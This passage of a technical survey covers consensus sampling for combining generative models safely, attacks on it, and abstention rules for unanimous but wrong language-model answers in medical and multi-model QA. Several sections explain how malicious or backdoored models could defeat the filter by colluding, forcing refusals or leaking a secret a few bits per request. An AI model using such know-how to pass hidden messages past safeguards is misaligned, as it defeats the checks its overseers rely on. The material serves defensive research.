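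The first step of the proof also gives the abstention rate. Each round produces an answer with probability

$$Z = \sum_y \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y),$$

so the algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. More rounds mean fewer refusals but a weaker limit on risk. Kalai and colleagues proved that this trade-off is the best possible. No other rule can improve the worst-case limit on risk for the same models without abstaining more often.

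When the two safe models share only V, the pointwise median always returns V, while consensus sampling with $s = 2$ and $R = 3$ returns it about 3% of the time and otherwise abstains.

### Two experiments

In their first experiment, Kalai and colleagues replaced the models with three simple sources that each produce a string of 64 zeros and ones. One safe source chose each digit by a fair coin toss, and the other safe source made each digit a one with a probability of 52%. The unsafe source also used fair coin tosses, except at secret positions, where the digits spelled a message of 1 to 16 digits. They ran the algorithm 20,000 times for each combination of message length and number of rounds.

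Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much more than short ones, as the theorem predicts. A fair coin matches a one-digit message half the time by chance, and the algorithm is not designed to reject outputs that the safe sources often produce. If both safe sources tossed fair coins, the formulas imply that an eight-digit message would appear in about 0.8% of the algorithm's answers, compared with 34% of the outputs of a randomly chosen source.

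The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, which generates images from tokens. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", two sources generated ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 images that contained one. The next table compares the refusals predicted by the formula with those observed.

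| Rounds | Predicted refusals | Observed refusals | Images with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0% | 0 |

With only 30 prompts, zero unsafe images is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, and the differences between predicted and observed refusals could easily be due to chance. The test was also easy because both ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was complete, and the third source gave its own image a probability of one and every other image zero. This is essentially the example with A, B and V, applied to images. Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check. It confirms that the algorithm works with real image probabilities, but not that independently trained models would agree often enough for the algorithm to be useful.

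### How much real models overlap

If a majority of the models is safe, the overlap among the safe models limits how often the algorithm abstains:

$$\Pr[\text{abstain}] \le \left(1 - \frac{\Delta(S)}{s}\right)^R.$$

For three models, two of which are safe and overlap by 0.2, this is at most $0.9^R$, or 35% after ten rounds. But even harmless language models may overlap far less on long texts, because small differences in style accumulate.

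Vyas and colleagues measured the agreement between two language models trained in the same way on separate data. For models with 350 million parameters, the average loss was 0.228 bits per token, so the models typically shared about 85% of their probability for the next token. Multiplying this share over 100 tokens gives an estimated overlap of about one in seven million. The true overlap of whole texts is larger, because a token that is more probable under one model can offset a later token that is more probable under the other. But if the estimate were right and a third model had no overlap with these two, consensus sampling would need about ten million rounds to answer half of all requests. The theorem's bound on risk would then be ten million times the risk of the safe models.

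Even identical models can overlap less than expected when different software runs them. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same small language model on two widely used serving programs, which differ in details such as the order of arithmetic operations. For one prompt and 500-token texts, the overlap was only 0.41. If a third model had no overlap with these two, consensus sampling would abstain half the time after three rounds and about 10% of the time after ten.

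Price and colleagues also found that the programs' built-in functions for scoring a text return somewhat different probabilities from those used to generate it. Consensus sampling assumes exact probabilities, so an operator would have to measure them carefully. Many commercial services do not provide them at all.

Requiring models to agree on each token instead of the whole text can increase overlap. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) combines two models token by token and keeps the text about equally likely under both, which makes them copy fewer memorised passages. But agreeing on each token can produce a different text from agreeing on the whole. Chan and colleagues combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Combining them token by token gave too much weight to endings such as "a great guy", because many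 possible endings begin with "a", whereas combining the probabilities of whole texts gave more weight to "Carl Sagan", who fits both prompts.

Kalai and colleagues suggest other remedies. Short or tightly specified outputs, such as chemical formulas, leave less room for differences in style. A small trusted model could write every answer, using short hints from several larger models, so that all the candidates come from similar distributions. The operator could also multiply the acceptance probability by $2^L$, up to a maximum of 1. This reduces refusals but multiplies the limit on risk by $2^L$.

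Vyas and colleagues showed in an experiment that such a loose limit can still be useful. They trained an image generator on a collection that contained many copies of two pictures, and rejected any image whose probability was more than $2^{500}$ times what a model trained without that picture would give it. None of 2,000 accepted images was a copy, and the filter rejected only 3.5% of the generator's output. But their generator was not designed to evade the filter, and a malicious model might raise the probability of unwanted outputs as far as the limit allows.

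### Shared faults and repeated calls

The theorem compares the algorithm with the safest models it combines, so it offers little protection when all the models have the same fault. Suppose three identical models write a program with the same security flaw 40% of the time. The models agree on the probability of each candidate, so the algorithm always accepts the first one it draws. It therefore never abstains and returns the flawed program 40% of the time. Consensus sampling needs $s$ models whose risk is already low, just as the rule that uses every classifier fitting the data needs the correct classifier to be among them.

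Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than $k - s$ of the models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and some jailbreaks work on many models at once. Using models from different developers makes shared faults less likely, but probably also reduces the models' overlap and so increases refusals.

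The algorithm also discards good answers that only one model would give. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because the one exceptional model could be the malicious one. They cite an apparently well-designed random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted and that turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

The guarantee applies to only one request at a time. Any malicious members can influence an answer no more than if they chose one of $R$ candidates written by the safe models or chose to abstain. That is a choice among $R + 1$ options, so one request can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of secret information, or two bits with three rounds. The credit card number in the image experiment has 67 bits, so the guarantee does not rule out leaking all of it over 34 requests.

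### Reliable Consensus Sampling

A malicious model can also sabotage consensus sampling by making it abstain. The third model in the example does this by giving A and B zero probability. If it behaved like the other two, the algorithm would always answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that frequent refusals make the method impractical for ordinary work, and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never refuses.

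The new version runs the same $R$ rounds but records the rejected candidates and their acceptance ratios. If every round fails, it starts what the paper calls the trace phase. It takes up to $s$ candidates with the highest ratios, adds up the $k - s$ largest probabilities that the models assigned to each, and returns the candidate with the highest total. The reasoning is that malicious models can assign low probability to a good answer, but the largest probabilities will then come from the safe models.

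Malicious models can undermine this remedy by also giving a bad answer a very high probability. In the example with A, B and V, the trace phase begins 12.5% of the time, after three rejections. Two thirds of rejected candidates are V, because the algorithm rejects V every time and A or B only a quarter of the time. If at least two of the three rejected candidates are V, then V is among the two candidates with the highest ratios. The algorithm then returns V, because V's largest probability is 1, compared with 0.5 for A or B. This happens in 20 out of 27 trace phases, so Reliable Consensus Sampling returns V about 9% of the time, whereas the original algorithm never does. With a single round, it would return whatever it had drawn, which is no safer than picking a model at random.

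The paper's guarantee allows for this. It limits the risk to

$$q(U) \le R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U),$$

where $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the probability that the trace phase returns an unsafe output. The paper treats the second term as negligible because $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks as the number of rounds grows. But if the models overlap little, $Z$ is close to zero and the term stays large for any practical number of rounds. The original algorithm would abstain in exactly the cases where the trace phase takes over, so the second term matters most when refusals are common.

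They were common in the paper's experiments. The safe models' probabilities came from three Qwen language models responding to harmful requests, and altered versions of these probabilities simulated the unsafe models. The table gives average results for three conditions. In the third, the unsafe models colluded. The paper reports how often the answer came from a safe model and how often the algorithm refused. The other two columns are calculated from those figures.

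| Condition | Algorithm | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Refused | Unsafe models' share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Original | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% | 27.7% |
| Safe majority | Reliable | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | Original | 15.83% | 11.65% | 72.52% | 42.4% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable | 81.49% | 18.51% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Collusion | Original | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% | 91.5% |
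| Collusion | Reliable | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% | 32.1% |

The paper emphasises the large increase in answers from safe models. Much of this increase comes from answering requests that the original algorithm refused, and the paper counts those refusals against the original. Per request, the new version returned more answers from unsafe models in every condition, and about twice as many under collusion. Its advantage is that a larger share of its answers came from safe models, especially under collusion, where the original did very badly.

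These figures record which model wrote the answer, not whether the answer was harmful. An unsafe model can write a harmless text that the safe models would also have written, and returning that text is not a failure under the original theorem. The experiments therefore do not test the limit on risk guaranteed for either algorithm.

An extension of the method uses later feedback. If someone finds that an answer was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and excludes it from similar tasks in future. In the simulations, this identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. But the extension depends on someone recognising that an answer is unsafe, which may be impossible when the answer contains the kind of hidden message that consensus sampling was designed to stop.

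Which version is better depends on how bad a refusal is compared with returning the unsafe output V. If returning V has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of $t$, as in Chow's analysis, the original algorithm has an expected penalty of $0.125t$ in the example, and Reliable Consensus Sampling has one of about 0.093. The original is therefore better unless the penalty for abstaining is at least 74% of the penalty for returning V.

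## Unanimous language models on medical questions

Counting votes makes sense again when a language model only has to choose an option in a multiple-choice question. Many systems ask the model the same question several times and trust an answer it repeats. In a 2026 test on medical exam questions, a small model gave the same answer all eight times to more than half of the questions, and about one in seven of those answers was wrong. Since vote counts cannot distinguish the wrong unanimous answers from the right ones, researchers have turned to the model's stated reasons, retrieved documents and other models.

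### Self-consistency

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a vote among several answers from one model. The model reasons step by step before answering, and because it picks its words partly at random, repeated runs can follow different reasoning and reach different answers. The system returns the most common answer. For the tested models, this was considerably more accurate than using a single answer.

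A designer can turn this vote into a consensus rule by having the system abstain when fewer than, say, 80% of the samples agree. The idea is that the samples will disagree when the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

Eight separate samples from one model measure how strongly that model prefers an answer, and should not be counted as eight independent judges. If a model picks a particular wrong option 95% of the time, eight samples will all choose that option 66% of the time. Taking a hundred samples would only measure the preference more precisely.

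Language models often strongly prefer a wrong answer on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement less often and was then wrong 36% of the time, although it was slightly more accurate overall. Students collected the data for a course and did not record the exact model versions, but in a small rerun with known versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent but not more accurate.

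Long reasoning can make a model's errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and nothing else about the models changed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting improved accuracy by about as much with reasoning as without. But a rule that abstains when answers are scattered would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

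Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which 15 samples and the model's default answer all express the same wrong answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer scattered errors than smaller ones, but about as many of these self-consistent errors. They tested semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. For one Llama model on science questions, it separated scattered errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but self-consistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.46. A result near or below 0.5 is almost inevitable because self-consistent errors have zero entropy by definition, while some right answers have more.

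### A medical system that stops at unanimity

*Unanimously Wrong* examines a published question-answering system that relies on this kind of agreement. Most of the tests use Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters.

1. The model answers the question eight times and gives its reasons each time.
2. If all eight answers agree, the system returns that answer.
3. Otherwise, the model identifies the points in dispute and writes search queries about them. The system retrieves medical texts, and the model answers eight more times with those texts and the earlier answers in view.
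4. The system repeats this until the answers agree or eight rounds have passed.

The table shows how often the first eight answers agreed on four sets of questions, and how often they were then wrong.

| Questions | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

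On MedQA, all eight votes in the first round agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. Any threshold on the vote either accepts all 746 answers, with a selective error of 13.4%, or refuses them all. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Taking 80 samples instead of eight would break some of the ties, but only where the model sometimes picks another option.

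The final vote is hardly more useful over the whole of MedQA, where its AUROC is 0.512. The system runs more rounds until the answers agree, so nearly every question ends with a unanimous vote. The prompts for later rounds include an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which encourages agreement whether or not the answer is right.

How the answers came to agree is more informative. The error rate was 13.4% when they agreed at once but 58.2% when agreement took until the fourth round. The study's refusal method, ProbeGuard, therefore uses the system's log. One of its measures is the leading answer's share of the votes, averaged over the rounds. If that answer gets five of the eight votes, then six, then all eight, the average is 0.79, compared with 1 for immediate unanimity. Other measures include how often the lead changed and how long a dissenting answer lasted. A statistical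 model combines 34 such measures into one score, which has an AUROC of 0.696 on MedQA.

Comparing 0.696 with 0.512 overstates the log's value, because most of the improvement comes from using the first vote instead of the last. The share of samples that agree in the first round already gives an AUROC of 0.677, and the entropy of the first-round answers gives 0.681. On the MMLU-Pro medical questions, the combined score is almost equal to first-round entropy (0.704 against 0.703). ProbeGuard is more useful on questions that were unanimous from the start, where the votes contain no information.

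### Checking the reasons and looking for counter-evidence

For these questions, ProbeGuard first checks whether the eight explanations support one another. It extracts the concluding claims from each explanation, and a separate language model estimates the probability $e_{ij}$ that claim $i$ implies claim $j$. ProbeGuard takes the lower probability of the two directions for each of the 28 pairs and averages the results:

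$$\text{support} = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{i<j}\min(e_{ij}, e_{ji}).$$

The support score is based on the idea that a model will cite the same mechanism each time if it has learned the answer, and a different justification each time if it hasn't. But explanations can also agree because they share a misconception. In one of the study's examples, a patient develops pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. All eight answers wrongly named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, and all eight explanations relied on what usually causes pneumonia outside hospital. This may be why the support score is weak, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA's unanimous questions.

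ProbeGuard also searches for evidence against the answer. The model writes two to four search queries to challenge the consensus, the system retrieves up to eight documents, and the model answers eight more times with those documents in view. The keep rate is the share of new answers that match the consensus. In the pneumonia case, the queries were about infections caught in hospital, and the model switched to the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*, all eight times.

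The study also tested whether the documents caused such changes or whether challenging the model was enough. The table shows how often the majority answer changed on the 746 MedQA questions.

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge the answer | Counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge the answer | None | 0% | 0% |
| Challenge the answer | Unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
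| Neutral | Counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The content of the documents clearly matters, but most wrong answers did not change. Refusing only the questions whose majority answer changed would remove 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones, lowering the selective error only from 13.4% to 12.2%. The keep rate is more useful as a graded score because it also reflects changes in only two or three of the eight answers. Its AUROC is 0.642, which rises to 0.685 when ProbeGuard adds the support score and to 0.730 when it also includes the probability the model assigned to its own text.

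The check takes a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to produce the original answer. Models also differ in how readily they change their answers. Llama-3.1-8B changed up to 28% of its right answers and 54% of its wrong ones, so a keep rate that is suspicious for one model may be normal for another.

### A threshold with a guarantee

ProbeGuard chooses its threshold with Learn-then-Test. This method tests thresholds on a calibration set of questions with known answers, and accepts a threshold only if it gives so few errors that luck is an unlikely explanation. The designer sets a target $\alpha$ for the selective error and an allowed probability $\delta$ that the true selective error exceeds $\alpha$. The study set $\delta$ to 5%.

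1. For each of 20 coverage levels, from 5% to 100%, find the threshold that answers that share of the calibration questions.
2. Count the answered questions $n$ and the errors $E$ among them.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true selective error were exactly $\alpha$:
$$p = \Pr[\text{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le E].$$
4. Accept the threshold only if $p \le \delta/40$, and use the accepted threshold with the highest coverage.

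The division by 40 allows for 20 thresholds in each of two groups: questions whose answers were unanimous immediately and questions whose answers became unanimous later. The system does not answer questions that never reached unanimity. With probability at least 95%, both chosen thresholds keep the selective error at or below the target.

With a small calibration sample, the method accepts a threshold only if the observed error is well below the target. If the target is 15% and the method answers 200 calibration questions at a given threshold, it accepts that threshold only if at most 15 answers (7.5%) are wrong. This helps explain why the selective error was well below the target. On the MedQA questions where the models agreed immediately, ProbeGuard answered 55.3%, with a selective error of 9.0%. Per 1,000 such questions, it avoids about 84 of the 134 errors but also refuses about 363 right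 answers, more than four for each error avoided.

The 15% target is also easy to meet, because answering every unanimous question gives an error rate of only 13.4%. With enough calibration questions, the same test could certify a system that answers every unanimous question. Enlarging the calibration set raised coverage at this target to 89.2%. A 10% target is a better test of the value of ProbeGuard's signals. The method could certify that target only with the larger calibration set, and it then answered 21.9% of the unanimous questions, with a selective error of 6.5%.

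### Questions unlike the calibration set

The guarantee assumes that future questions are independent draws from the same source as the calibration questions. Errors in the calibration set then reflect the error rate the system will have in use. If the source changes, the new error rate can be anything.

Suppose a hospital calibrates the system on questions like those in MedQA, but one in ten of its questions with unanimous answers is as difficult as those in MedXpertQA. If ProbeGuard answers the same share of both kinds and fails to filter the errors on the difficult ones, its selective error is 0.9 × 9.0% + 0.1 × 79.0%, or 16%. That is above the target, even though the calibration was done correctly. The problem is worse for an OOD question with no right option, because any option the system chooses is wrong. The counter-evidence might change the model's answer to such a question, but the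 calibration doesn't measure how often.

A change in the mix of familiar questions can have a similar effect. On emergency medicine, 26.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and ProbeGuard's selective error was 19.1%. This is compatible with the guarantee, which covers the average over all specialties, but the 15% figure would mislead an emergency department that relied on it. The sample is small, with only 42 emergency questions. Pooling MedQA with the MMLU-Pro medical questions for calibration did not help either, because the method then could not certify any threshold.

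### A panel of three models

Models from different developers might not share misconceptions the way samples of one model can. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on questions from eight subjects, mostly with ten options. Each model gave a probability for every option, then read a summary of the panel's responses and answered again, for four rounds in all.

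By the last round, all three models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions. Agreement that emerged during the debate was much less reliable than agreement from the start. When the models first disagreed on a health question, they ended up unanimously wrong 32% of the time, compared with 8% when they agreed from the start. A system that uses only the final vote discards the information about whether the models first disagreed, as the medical system did.

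Wang and colleagues decide when to refuse with conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. They average the three models' probabilities to get $P(y \mid x)$ for each option $y$. For every calibration question, they compute how much probability the panel failed to give the right answer $y_i$,

$$s_i = 1 - P(y_i \mid x_i),$$

and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these $n$ values as the limit $\hat q$. For a new question, the set contains every option with $P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \hat q$. If it contains one option, the system answers. If it contains several, a person chooses among them, and if it is empty, a person reviews the whole question.

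For health, with 409 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is the 390th smallest value, which was 0.992 in the last round. Any option with an average probability of at least 0.8% therefore stays in the set. A second option at that level is enough for a refusal, even if all three models favour the same answer.

If the calibration and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the right answer with at least 95% probability. This guarantee applies to a round fixed in advance, not to a system that stops as soon as a set shrinks to one option. It also does not limit the selective error. A system could return all ten options for 60% of questions and a single option for the rest, get one in eight of those wrong, and still meet the 95% target.

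The next table compares this rule with simpler ones on the 4,020 questions where the models ended up unanimous. Without refusals, 14.6% of these answers would be wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the reported refusal rates.

| Refusal rule | Wrong answers refused | Right answers refused | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% | 61% | 4.3% |
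| Top probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% | 66% | 4.6% |
| Top probability, calibrated threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% | 60% | 5.0% |
| Entropy, calibrated threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% | 58% | 5.0% |

The conformal rule withholds slightly more wrong answers than a fixed threshold of 0.95, but it also withholds more right ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler rules are competitive. Unlike those rules, the conformal rule provides a guarantee and gives the reviewer a short list of options. All four rules work because they use the models' probabilities, which still differ when the votes are identical.

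The results behind these averages differed widely between subjects. On the health questions, the conformal rule refused 88.1% of the unanimous wrong answers but also 69.3% of the right ones. In mathematics, it refused only 11.4% of the unanimous wrong answers. The panel was right on 94% of the mathematics questions, so sets with a single option almost met the 95% target, and calibration kept only options with a probability of at least 26%. If the panel gives a wrong answer a probability of 80%, no alternative can reach 26%, and the system returns the wrong answer.

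A stricter target does not solve this. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit depends on the few calibration questions on which the panel was confidently wrong and gave the right answer almost no probability, so nearly every option stays in the set. By the last round, the sets for health questions contained 8.8 of the ten options on average, too many to help a reviewer much.

### How often models from different developers share errors

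*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong answers from hundreds of models. When two models were both wrong on four-option questions, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, in a comparison limited to models from different developers.

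Some wrong options are tempting enough that several models choose them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. For $k$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of votes is

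$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine models from seven developers had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but on 22 of those they split between the two wrong answers, so an ensemble that required unanimity would have abstained.

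The average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the share predicted from pairwise correlations. No vote among these models can therefore be right on more than 94.8%. A consensus rule might still abstain on many of the 17, since wrong answers to open-ended problems can differ.

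Choosing models from different developers may therefore help less than choosing more accurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether a claim is true. If the two wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

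$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two classifiers each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces that rate to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within model families (0.36) and across them (0.26), using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. In their data, pairing models from different families reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly.

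They also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that both models accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, so it too is less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

Tan and colleagues found that when one Qwen model repeated the same wrong answer in every sample, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. This more encouraging figure is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues included questions that the Llama model answered correctly, counted a shared error only when the Llama model's samples were also unanimous, and used open-ended questions, which allow many more wrong answers. A second model can therefore expose many of the errors that repeated sampling misses. On science questions, a detector that used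 one Llama model's internal activity found that model's self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.79. Adding the internal activity of a Qwen model that had read the same answer raised the AUROC to 0.87.
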